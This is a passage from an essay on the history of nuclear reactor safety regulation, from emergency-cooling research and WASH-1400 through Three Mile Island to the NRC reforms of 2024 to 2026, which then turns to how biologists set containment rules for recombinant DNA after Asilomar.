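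Some of the AEC's own experts publicly disagreed with its criteria. Articles in the journal *Science* alleged that Shaw's division had moved money from water-reactor safety to breeder reactors and barred safety researchers from speaking directly to the regulatory staff. Press reports also accused the AEC of harassing employees who wanted stricter standards. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of reactor regulation, leaves open whether the AEC interfered with the research, but confirms that safety work had to compete for money with more popular development programmes.

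The AEC's final rule, issued in January 1974, limited the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). It also limited how much of the cladding could react with steam, because badly oxidised tubes can shatter when cold water reaches them. Appendix K of the rule set out how owners should do the calculations and required pessimistic assumptions wherever knowledge was poor. The final rule changed the interim criteria only slightly, but according to the NRC, it led some manufacturers to redesign their fuel and one electricity company to close an older plant because the alterations would have cost too much.

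The hearings also helped to end the AEC. In 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took water-reactor safety research away from Shaw's division and sought much more money for it. Critics still objected to the AEC's double role, and the agency had lost public trust over radiation limits, waste disposal and the hot water that power stations discharged into rivers. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted a new agency partly to license reactors faster. Congress split up the AEC in 1974 with support from both those who wanted stricter regulation and those who wanted faster approvals. The law gave the new NRC a legally protected research office, so safety researchers no longer had to compete with reactor developers inside the same agency.

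The hearings did not settle the technical dispute either. In 1975 Physics Today printed a summary in which a study group on water-reactor safety called for a "greatly expanded and somewhat redirected" research programme.

### What LOFT found

LOFT's engineers began tests without nuclear fuel in 1976 and first tested a large pipe break with nuclear fuel in December 1978. Electricity companies had ordered 72 reactors from 1965 to 1968, at least ten years before the 1978 test.

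The LOFT results were much better than the Semiscale experiments had suggested. In *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989) report that only a small part of the emergency water was lost through the break. They conclude that this loss, one of the main worries in licensing, was "not of concern". Fuel temperatures stayed well below the legal limit, even when the engineers deliberately weakened the emergency cooling.

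The engineers also found, unexpectedly, that in some tests water cooled the fuel within the first moments of the accident, before the emergency supply had taken effect. They suspected the temperature sensors attached to the outside of the fuel rods, which could act as cooling fins. Further experiments confirmed that the early cooling was real, though the sensors had exaggerated it somewhat. It depended on how the main pumps behaved, so the engineers ran two tests with the pumps set up to prevent it. Even the newer computer programs predicted the early cooling poorly.

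LOFT was a small model, with about one-sixtieth the power of a large commercial reactor, so the old objection about scale also applied to its reassuring results. The NRC therefore also relied on tests in other apparatus of different sizes. Its notice in the Federal Register (1988) reported that the first full-scale test of water loss had shown a larger safety margin than the small tests suggested.

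*Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide* (Minners, 1985) commented on a draft paper in which NRC staff argued for relaxing the 1974 rule. The staff wrote that temperatures in LOFT had been more than 600°F (about 330°C) lower than calculated under Appendix K. They attributed the Semiscale result to the tiny apparatus and the timing of the water injection. They also answered the ACRS's 1967 question, writing that experiments had shown that swollen fuel rods did not make cooling worse as water refilled the core.

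The research found some old assumptions too cautious, but one formula that Appendix K allowed could overstate how quickly heat left the fuel. The NRC removed the formula from the approved list but let owners keep it in existing calculations, because other assumptions more than made up for the error.

### What the research was worth

The draft paper put the NRC's spending on emergency cooling research since 1974 at over $700 million. The staff estimated that the Department of Energy and its predecessors, American industry and foreign researchers had together spent a similar amount, bringing the total to more than $1.5 billion. The NRC's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, which summarises the work on loss-of-coolant accidents, has 736 references.

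In September 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let owners use realistic calculations if they also estimated the uncertainty and showed that the core would very probably stay within the existing limits. Plants could use the extra margin to get more from their fuel, carry out fewer inspections or raise their power. The staff estimated that power could rise by no more than about 5%. The draft paper valued the additional electricity at several hundred million dollars a year. At $300 million a year, it would add up to the $1.5 billion in five years, ignoring interest and inflation.

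That estimate was uncertain. Minners, who headed the NRC's safety programme evaluation branch, called the assumed 5% increase in power "unsupported" and thought the economic analysis might contain errors. He still supported the change, because even a small increase in power would make it worthwhile. He also thought the NRC should act without waiting for industry to ask. The savings would go to electricity customers, so neither the electricity companies nor the manufacturers had much reason to press for them.

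Owners were also slow to adopt the new method. In 2000, twelve years after the change, the NRC reported that most emergency cooling evaluations still followed Appendix K. Some owners may not have needed extra margin, but the actual savings were probably smaller than those in an industry-wide forecast.

One commenter on the proposal objected that its only purpose was to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that the margins had "served the public well in 1974", when engineers knew little about emergency cooling, but that companies could now spend the money better on other safety problems. The reply is reasonable on this point, since strict rules made sense when so little was known, and research later provided evidence for relaxing them.

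But most of this money went to research that was done late. The savings came from lifting restrictions that the AEC had imposed because it lacked the evidence LOFT was supposed to provide. If those restrictions cost several hundred million dollars a year by the mid-1980s, the $5.2 million budgeted for LOFT in 1966 was very small by comparison. Finishing LOFT on time would not have avoided the whole cost, since the NRC also needed better computer programs and results from many other experiments. Even so, a few good results before 1971 could have shown whether the Semiscale problem was likely to occur in a real reactor.

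The direct gain in safety is harder to find. The NRC wrote in its 1988 notice that a large pipe break was so unlikely that the choice between the old and new calculations made little difference to public risk. Small leaks were more likely, and the NRC had told the industry to improve its calculations for them after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

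## Did the early work help when reactor accidents came?

Designers built emergency cooling for the sudden break of a large pipe, which they considered the worst plausible accident. But a smaller failure could pose more danger overall if it happened much more often, and engineers could tell whether it did only by estimating how likely each accident was.

### Fault trees and shared causes

In 1962 engineers at Bell Labs developed the fault tree for the US ballistic missile programme. To build one, an analyst starts with a failure, such as no emergency water reaching the core, and works backwards through everything that could cause it. If several parts must fail to cause it, and they fail independently, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure. If any one part's failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

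An event tree runs forward from a mishap, such as a leaking pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts use fault trees to calculate the probability of each branch, then estimate how much harm each path through the event tree would do.

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can supply enough water, and each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

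0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that one tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake the same maintenance crew made twice. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, which leaves each pump a 0.009 chance of failing by itself:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 1 in 925

The two pumps now fail together almost eleven times as often, although each is as reliable as before. Adding more pumps doesn't help much if the shared cause disables them all.

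| | Independent failures | One tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three pumps | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Shared causes can be ordinary. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and, according to Walker and Wellock, nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

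### One in 400 trillion

The accident probabilities that contractors produced in the 1960s varied so widely that the AEC's staff considered them useless. The next dispute was about reactor shutdown systems. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, asked what would happen if the control rods failed to go in after a routine disturbance, such as an interruption in the water supply to the boilers. Each plant had such a disturbance about once a year, and he estimated that the shutdown system would fail once in every 1,000 times it was needed. A fleet of 1,000 reactors would therefore have about one such failure a year.

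General Electric put the chance of a shutdown system failing at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 400 trillion. The AEC staff put it at 10⁻³, about 400 billion times higher. Wellock reports that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

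Simple multiplication can produce a number like General Electric's. If five components each fail once in 1,000 demands, the probability that all five fail together is 10⁻¹⁵, as long as no single cause can disable them all. Epler had allowed for shared causes, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

The AEC's staff had a similar difficulty with their own informal targets, which were at most one major accident per million reactor-years and at most one per ten million from any single cause. Confirming that reactors met them would have taken generations of operating experience.

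### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC commissioned the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a full risk assessment. A senator had asked for the unpublished 1965 update of WASH-740, the AEC's alarming 1957 study of accident damage, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental reviews. The AEC's general manager hoped the new study would supersede WASH-740.

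The AEC first planned to assign a few employees and spend about $200,000, but the study eventually employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. The team analysed two plants in detail, a pressurised-water reactor at Surry in Virginia and a boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

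The AEC's leaders expected reassuring results. In May 1973 Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate that the chance of a core-melt accident with serious health effects was one in a million, though he had done little fault-tree work. That September he told Congress he expected results "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

In the draft of August 1974, Rasmussen and Levine now estimated that a serious core accident would happen about once in 17,000 reactor-years, while most experts had assumed that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that meant one accident every 170 years instead of one every 10,000. They found that most such accidents would do little harm outside the plant. They also found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on for a decade.

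The executive summary of the final version, published in October 1975, compared reactors with fires, dam failures, air crashes and hurricanes, and concluded that reactors were much less dangerous. Critics objected that air crashes happen often enough to be counted, whereas Rasmussen's probabilities for reactor accidents were highly uncertain. They also thought he had missed some of the ways a major accident could start.

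The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It still endorsed the main report, but many news stories missed the distinction. According to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*, the belief that the whole study had been discredited made it uncertain whether the agency would use risk assessment at all.

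### The warning from Davis-Besse

By then a reactor in Ohio had already had the kind of small leak that WASH-1400 identified as a leading danger. A pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water under high pressure so it stays liquid. Operators control the pressure with a tank called the pressuriser, which has steam at the top and a relief valve that releases steam if the pressure gets too high.

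If the valve sticks open, water escapes and the pressure falls. Some of the remaining water then boils, and the steam can push water up into the pressuriser. To an operator watching the pressuriser's level, the system seems to be filling when it is emptying.

On 24 September 1977, a leak at the Davis-Besse plant caused pressure in the reactor to fall from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to an NRC record. The operators saw the water level rising and cut back the emergency water. There was no serious damage because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve.

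Several engineers understood how much worse it could have been. In November 1977, Joe Kelly of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, suggested that the company warn its customers. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a blog post hostile to much of the industry, the department responsible for operator training and procedures dismissed Kelly's suggestion, and one of its staff replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing.

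Kelly's colleague Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, tried again three months later. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) wrote of a "serious concern" that operators might stop the emergency pumps too early. He said they had to keep the water at full flow until it could make up for all the heat the reactor was producing.

An NRC official also warned in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, worked out the problem independently and sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the ACRS. None of them told the companies running the plants before the next accident.

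### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened as it should but failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators, worried about the rising water level in the pressuriser, reduced the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

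The leak went on for more than two hours. Over 100 alarms sounded, some instruments went off their scales, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. About half of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, appointed by President Carter, concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not interfered with the emergency water.

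At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling that had caused so much argument in the early 1970s did start when it was needed. The weak points were the training, the instructions and the control panel, which had received much less attention. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes the NRC's approach before the accident as regulating "power plants not people". Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, made a similar point in defence of the operators in the title of his account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

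NRC reviewers had made no systematic use of WASH-1400 because they still judged new designs mainly against a large pipe break, and a public quarrel over the study's executive summary gave them little reason to change. The Davis-Besse warnings were far more specific and required only a page of new instructions. But the engineers who wrote them had no authority over training, and nobody was responsible for getting warnings to the control rooms.

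Because they concentrated on the largest accident, regulators also misjudged how quickly hydrogen from overheated fuel could build up. During licensing, the plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would take weeks to become significant after a large pipe break. In the real accident, enough collected within ten hours to burn and raise the pressure inside the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch.

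### What stayed inside

The containment building survived the burn. The President's Commission gave these estimates for radioactive iodine, one of the most dangerous substances in a damaged core:

| Where the iodine was | Amount in curies |
|---|---|
| Reactor cooling system | 7.5 million |
| Water in the containment building | 10.6 million |
| Air in the containment building | About 36,000 |
| Tanks in a neighbouring building | 4 million |
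| Released to the environment in the first month | 13 to 17 |

The containment building was only part of the reason so little iodine escaped, because most of it stayed in water. About 4 million curies left the building through ordinary pipework and ended up in tanks next door. But the air inside the building held at least 2,000 times as much iodine as escaped into the environment, and much of that could have drifted away if the building had not been sealed. Between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of radioactive gases such as xenon also escaped. These gases are much less harmful than iodine because the body hardly absorbs them, and researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident.

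At Three Mile Island, the containment worked in a serious accident, more than twenty years after designers had adopted it. Pigford, a member of the President's Commission, argued in his *Supplemental View* that it would have protected the public even after a complete meltdown. He may have been right, but the melted fuel never broke through the pressure vessel, so the accident did not settle whether a containment building could survive a molten core on its floor, a question that had worried the ACRS since 1966.

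### Does hindsight flatter WASH-1400?

Wellock writes that WASH-1400 prophetically identified weaknesses that led to the accident. A blog post, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, is more sceptical. It examines whether the study was a good example of experts foreseeing a new danger and concludes that it was not a very useful one.

WASH-1400 fills 21 volumes and contains a huge number of small predictions, so a reader who already knows what happened can always find some that came true. One blogger gives the example of a passage on tidal waves, which looked impressive after the 2011 disaster in Japan. The study also did not cover the type of reactor at Three Mile Island. It predicted one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years, but the accident at Three Mile Island came after only about 500.

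If the study's rate was right, the chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%. The estimate was probably too low, at least for the plants and operators of the 1970s, though the accident could have been bad luck.

The President's Commission seems to disagree, since it concluded from WASH-1400 that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run. The two statements are compatible only if the commission was counting small leaks of this kind, most of which would not damage the core. By the study's figures, a small leak was quite likely but a melted core was not.

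The objection about picking out lucky predictions is weaker, because small leaks and human error were among WASH-1400's main results and were easy to find in its 21 volumes. The insight was not wholly new, though. In the late 1960s General Electric, despite its unbelievable arithmetic, had argued that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. WASH-1400 was a good guide to where regulators should look, but it predicted the frequency of accidents poorly. Dunn's memo would have been more useful to the operators at Three Mile Island than either kind of guidance.

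### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union lost control of a reactor during a test for which they had turned off its safety systems. An explosion blew off the top of the reactor, which had no containment building like those at American plants. Walker and Wellock note that iodine levels around Three Mile Island, some 5,000 miles from Chernobyl, were three times as high after the Chernobyl accident as after Three Mile Island's own. Soviet engineers had known since tests in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power in this type of reactor, but they had not corrected the fault.

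At Fukushima in Japan, a tsunami in March 2011 flooded the emergency power supplies, and decay heat melted three cores. These reactors had containment, but its design was early and fairly small, and the NRC describes it as vulnerable to burning gas. The containments leaked, and hydrogen exploded in the buildings around them. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres there, well above the ground the reactors stood on, but had not strengthened the defences.

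The least radioactive material escaped where the containment held, more escaped where it leaked, and the most escaped where there was none. Containment's designers would have predicted this pattern, but three accidents in very different reactors can't prove that containment made all the difference. In all three cases, engineers had identified the particular weakness at least a year beforehand, but the people who could have dealt with it did not act in time.

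### What the research community did next

By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC already had a group working on uses for risk assessment in regulation, which Levine had built around people from the Rasmussen study. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to collect reports of malfunctions, including small events that could combine with others to cause serious accidents. The reports gave risk analysts better failure data and made it harder to overlook another incident like the one at Davis-Besse.

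Progress was still slow. The NRC did not formally encourage the general use of PRA until 1995, sixteen years after the accident. It took until 2000 to begin a system of plant oversight that graded problems by their importance to safety.

Changes in the control room came sooner. The NRC tightened operator training and testing, encouraged the use of simulators and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Companies also had to improve their control rooms and emergency plans.

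The electricity companies created their own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. They had a strong common interest in doing so, because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO's staff inspect members' plants, compare their performance and review their training. They also pass on lessons from one plant's mishaps to the operators of others, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

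American plants later became much more reliable. Longstreth and colleagues compare capacity factors, which measure a plant's output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. In the 1980s the American average was just over 60%, against 68% in France and Japan and 74% in Germany. By 2000 American plants had begun to exceed 90%. A plant that goes from 60% to 90% produces 50% more electricity.

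These figures measure reliability, which is only an indirect measure of safety. Unplanned shutdowns strain safety systems, so a plant with fewer of them is usually safer, but owners also had commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. The data do not show how much INPO contributed compared with the NRC or ordinary competition. The reforms also did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse, the plant mentioned earlier, found that a small leak had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

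### Did caution make nuclear power too expensive?

The industry had complained about the cost of regulation since the 1960s. In 1975 Leonard Koch of the Illinois Power Company said that the licensing process would "strangle the nuclear power industry" without major changes. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) reports that a plant took about seven years to plan and build in 1967, and ten or eleven by the end of the 1970s. Owners also had to keep altering finished plants. By 1976 regulators had required 64 safety changes at the Humboldt Bay reactor in California, which had started up in 1962.

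Supporters of regulation could point to a 1979 finding by the Congressional Budget Office that about 80% of the delay at reactors under construction was due to private events and decisions unrelated to the NRC's rulings. These included strikes, shortages of materials, financing problems and some companies choosing to wait. Electricity companies had also stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

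But the 80% figure describes the period before the NRC tightened its rules. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took about six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, and the second, which received its permit in 1974, took thirteen. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity slowed many projects in those years, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra time was due to regulation. It does suggest that a figure from 1979 isn't enough to judge the 1980s.

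Critics also argue that if strict rules make nuclear power so expensive that companies burn coal instead, people breathe more pollution. But accidents are expensive too. The President's Commission estimated that Three Mile Island would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion even if the owner could repair the reactor, which never ran again. The NRC's staff later put the cost of all research on emergency cooling at a similar $1.5 billion, although the two figures cover different years.

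Much of the expense came from changing plants during or after construction, partly because safety research came late. Early rules can also be too strict, as some of the emergency cooling limits were.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

By the 2020s the critics had strong support in Washington. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. The act lowered licensing fees for new kinds of reactor and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that the agency would not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

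Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went much further. It accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. It ordered deadlines for licensing decisions and a wholesale revision of the agency's rules within 18 months. By July 2026 the NRC had begun more than 25 sets of rule changes.

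In March 2026 the NRC completed a new licensing route for advanced reactors, which Congress had asked for before the order. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing in general (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The agency also proposed to drop the principle that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the maximum doses would stay the same, with stricter precautions as workers' exposure approached them. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. Some experts doubt that very low doses do any harm. If they are right, the old principle makes plants spend money on reductions that don't protect anyone.

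In October, the NRC finished its first major change to reactor rules under the order. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies applying for a commercial licence can now use test results from demonstration reactors run under the energy or defence departments. They must identify any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety. That condition is sensible given the long argument over what small experiments could reveal about large reactors. Newsroom America also reports that the NRC completed another rule later that month, meant to settle most disputed licensing cases in about a year.

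Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but warn that too much reorganisation could slow the NRC and damage public trust in it. Some members of Congress also worry about the agency's independence, especially since the Trump administration fired one of its commissioners.

In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to narrow the work of the ACRS, the committee that grew out of Edward Teller's 1947 group. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the members will concentrate on significant safety questions, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The committee's chairman supports the change, and Longstreth and colleagues had recommended something similar. A familiar design probably needs less of the committee's time than a new one, but the reactor at Three Mile Island was a conventional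 design, and its danger came from an ordinary valve and a misleading water level. The new rule still lets the committee take up emerging safety issues of that kind. In 1978, however, its members had the Tennessee engineer's analysis, and no warning reached the plants.

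## How did biologists set rules for recombinant DNA?

On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object to an experiment Berg was planning. Pollack had no authority over Berg, just as Bert Dunn later had none over the reactor operators he tried to warn. But Berg consulted other biologists, some of whom shared the concern, and by autumn he had postponed the riskiest part of the experiment.

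Berg's group wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. They also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying its genes might settle in people's guts. Millions of people had already received the virus by accident, because manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in infected monkey cells. These people showed no sign of extra cancer, but nobody had yet studied them thoroughly.

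Persuasion worked less well in another case that year. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had found hybrids of SV40 and a virus that infects the lungs. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, pressed him for samples. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazard and take precautions, and NIH eventually adopted his idea of a signed agreement. A number of researchers then broke the agreement, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of NIH from 1975 to 1981.

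### From a phone call to a moratorium

Berg asked Pollack to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, met at Asilomar in January 1973. They found no proof that any known virus caused human cancer, but still recommended that laboratories stop workers from pipetting by mouth, use protective hoods and test staff for infection (Huzair, 2020, *Risk and regulatory culture*). The meeting could not impose these measures. One participant suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer. Watson disagreed because the people who died might have nothing to do with the research.

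By then, joining DNA had become much easier. Biologists had found an enzyme that leaves "sticky ends" when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it can join. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private research meeting, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to join two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic.

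Two listeners asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs set aside half an hour on the last morning, after many people had left. Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to set up a committee. Only a slim majority wanted to publish the request, according to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. The request appeared in the journal *Science* that September.

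The Academy put Berg in charge. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974, and in July they published a letter with four more signatories, including Boyer and Cohen. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also urged caution in putting animal DNA into bacteria, asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international conference.

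The signatories had no power to forbid anything, but they included some of the best-known people in the field and had the Academy's endorsement. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, writes that everyone observed the moratorium. Funders helped enforce it. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments, and French officials applied the same limits when they reviewed grants. The moratorium also covered only some experiments and turned out to last about seven months. The closest precedent for the moratorium was a 1940 agreement among physicists to withhold nuclear results that might help Germany and its allies build a bomb.

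### Four days at Asilomar

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg had chosen the scientists. He and the other organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

Three working groups presented proposals. The group on plasmids wanted to sort experiments into six classes and ban the most dangerous. The group on animal viruses thought existing rules for tumour viruses were enough for most of the work. Lewis, a member of that group, wrote a minority report asking biologists to wait for safer carriers.

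Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which members of the plasmid group had handled organisms that could cause them. They admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Biologists no longer had to choose between allowing everything and banning everything. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, also persuaded many of them that they could breed bacteria and carriers too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

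On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they might have to pay for any harm they caused, and that the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. The organisers stayed up to write a statement. The next morning, Brenner forced a vote, and nearly everyone agreed that work should resume with safeguards.

The final vote, on the whole statement, came as the lunch bell rang. One participant counted about four hands against. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg all voted no. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording, and Lederberg had warned earlier that the proposals might harden into legislation. Two others, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, later said they had also voted no. Anderson, one of the conference's harshest critics, voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The vote showed broad support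 for resuming research under some restrictions, but it did not reliably show what biologists thought of the details.

Berg, Brenner, Singer and their fellow organisers David Baltimore and Richard Roblin published the revised text in June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The *Summary Statement* set out two principles: containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions should start out strict and change as knowledge improved. The *Summary Statement* also called for biologists to put off a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

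### From statement to guidelines

The Asilomar conference had no legal authority, but NIH could act on its advice. NIH had created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after the conference closed. It recommended the Asilomar statement as interim rules, and NIH accepted.

Writing permanent rules took another sixteen months. In July 1975 the RAC approved a draft that many biologists considered weaker than the Asilomar statement, and 48 of them signed a protest. The committee appointed a new group to rewrite the draft. In December members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson then called a two-day public meeting, where lawyers, ethicists, students and a consumer advocate joined the scientists.

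NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the recommendations they replaced, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. NIH published them before finishing the environmental assessment that normally comes first. In the draft of that assessment, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), NIH officials explained that waiting several months would have made an escape more likely. They also acknowledged that their confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

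### How the containment levels worked

Biologists had to choose one level of physical containment and one of biological containment for each experiment. The four physical levels, P1 to P4, built on the four levels in the Asilomar statement.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good ordinary practice, such as disinfecting spills and not eating in the laboratory |
| P2 | Restricted access, no sucking up of liquids by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
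| P3 | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and air pressure kept below that of the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory with airlocks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of all air and waste |

Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) explains the biological levels, EK1 to EK3, which applied to *E. coli* and the plasmids or viruses that carried DNA into it. EK1 meant the common laboratory strain K-12 with a carrier that rarely moves to other bacteria. K-12 does not usually colonise a healthy gut, though it can survive passing through one. The guidelines advised people taking antibiotics to avoid the work because K-12 might colonise their guts more easily.

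For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacterium, the carrier that brought DNA into it, or both. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria could maintain the transferred DNA outside specially designed conditions. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and other relevant environments.

If a worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria that only just met the EK2 standard, the chance that any would survive with the foreign DNA was about 1 in 100,000. But a laboratory culture can hold a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres could contain ten trillion, and 100,000 of those might survive. The guidelines therefore also set a ten-litre limit on experiments with DNA known to make harmful products, unless the RAC made an exception.

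This standard was much easier to check than the AEC's accident targets for reactors, because a biologist could put a billion bacteria in a test tube and count the survivors the next day. But conditions in a test tube differ from those in the human gut, which was the reason for EK3.

NIH also expected natural rivals to outcompete most bacteria with foreign DNA. It calculated that a strain making up 90% of a population, but growing 10% more slowly than its rivals, would fall to one in a million after about 200 generations. At one generation an hour, that would take just over a week. Antibiotic resistance was an exception because it could help a bacterium survive. The guidelines prohibited spreading it to new microbes if that might make a useful drug less effective.

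The required levels depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. These are the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which biologists cut up all of an organism's DNA and insert the mixture of pieces:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
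| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Monkeys and other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

A biologist who wanted to copy a chicken gene by experimenting with all of the bird's DNA had to work at containment levels P3 and EK2, because some unknown piece might be harmful. If the biologist first purified the gene to 99% and had evidence that it was harmless, either level could drop by one step.

A shotgun experiment with monkey DNA needed more protection. Monkeys are closely related to humans, so their cells may contain viruses that can infect people, and their genes are more likely to work in a human body. Nobody had yet produced an EK3 system, so in practice the biologist needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

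These rankings were educated guesses, much like the accident probabilities that experts supplied for WASH-740. But biologists used them to decide which experiments needed the most care, and didn't have to multiply them together to estimate the risk to the public. The guidelines also called for a review at least once a year, and moving an experiment from P3 to P2 was far easier than rebuilding a reactor. Both fit Collingridge's advice to make decisions easy to correct.

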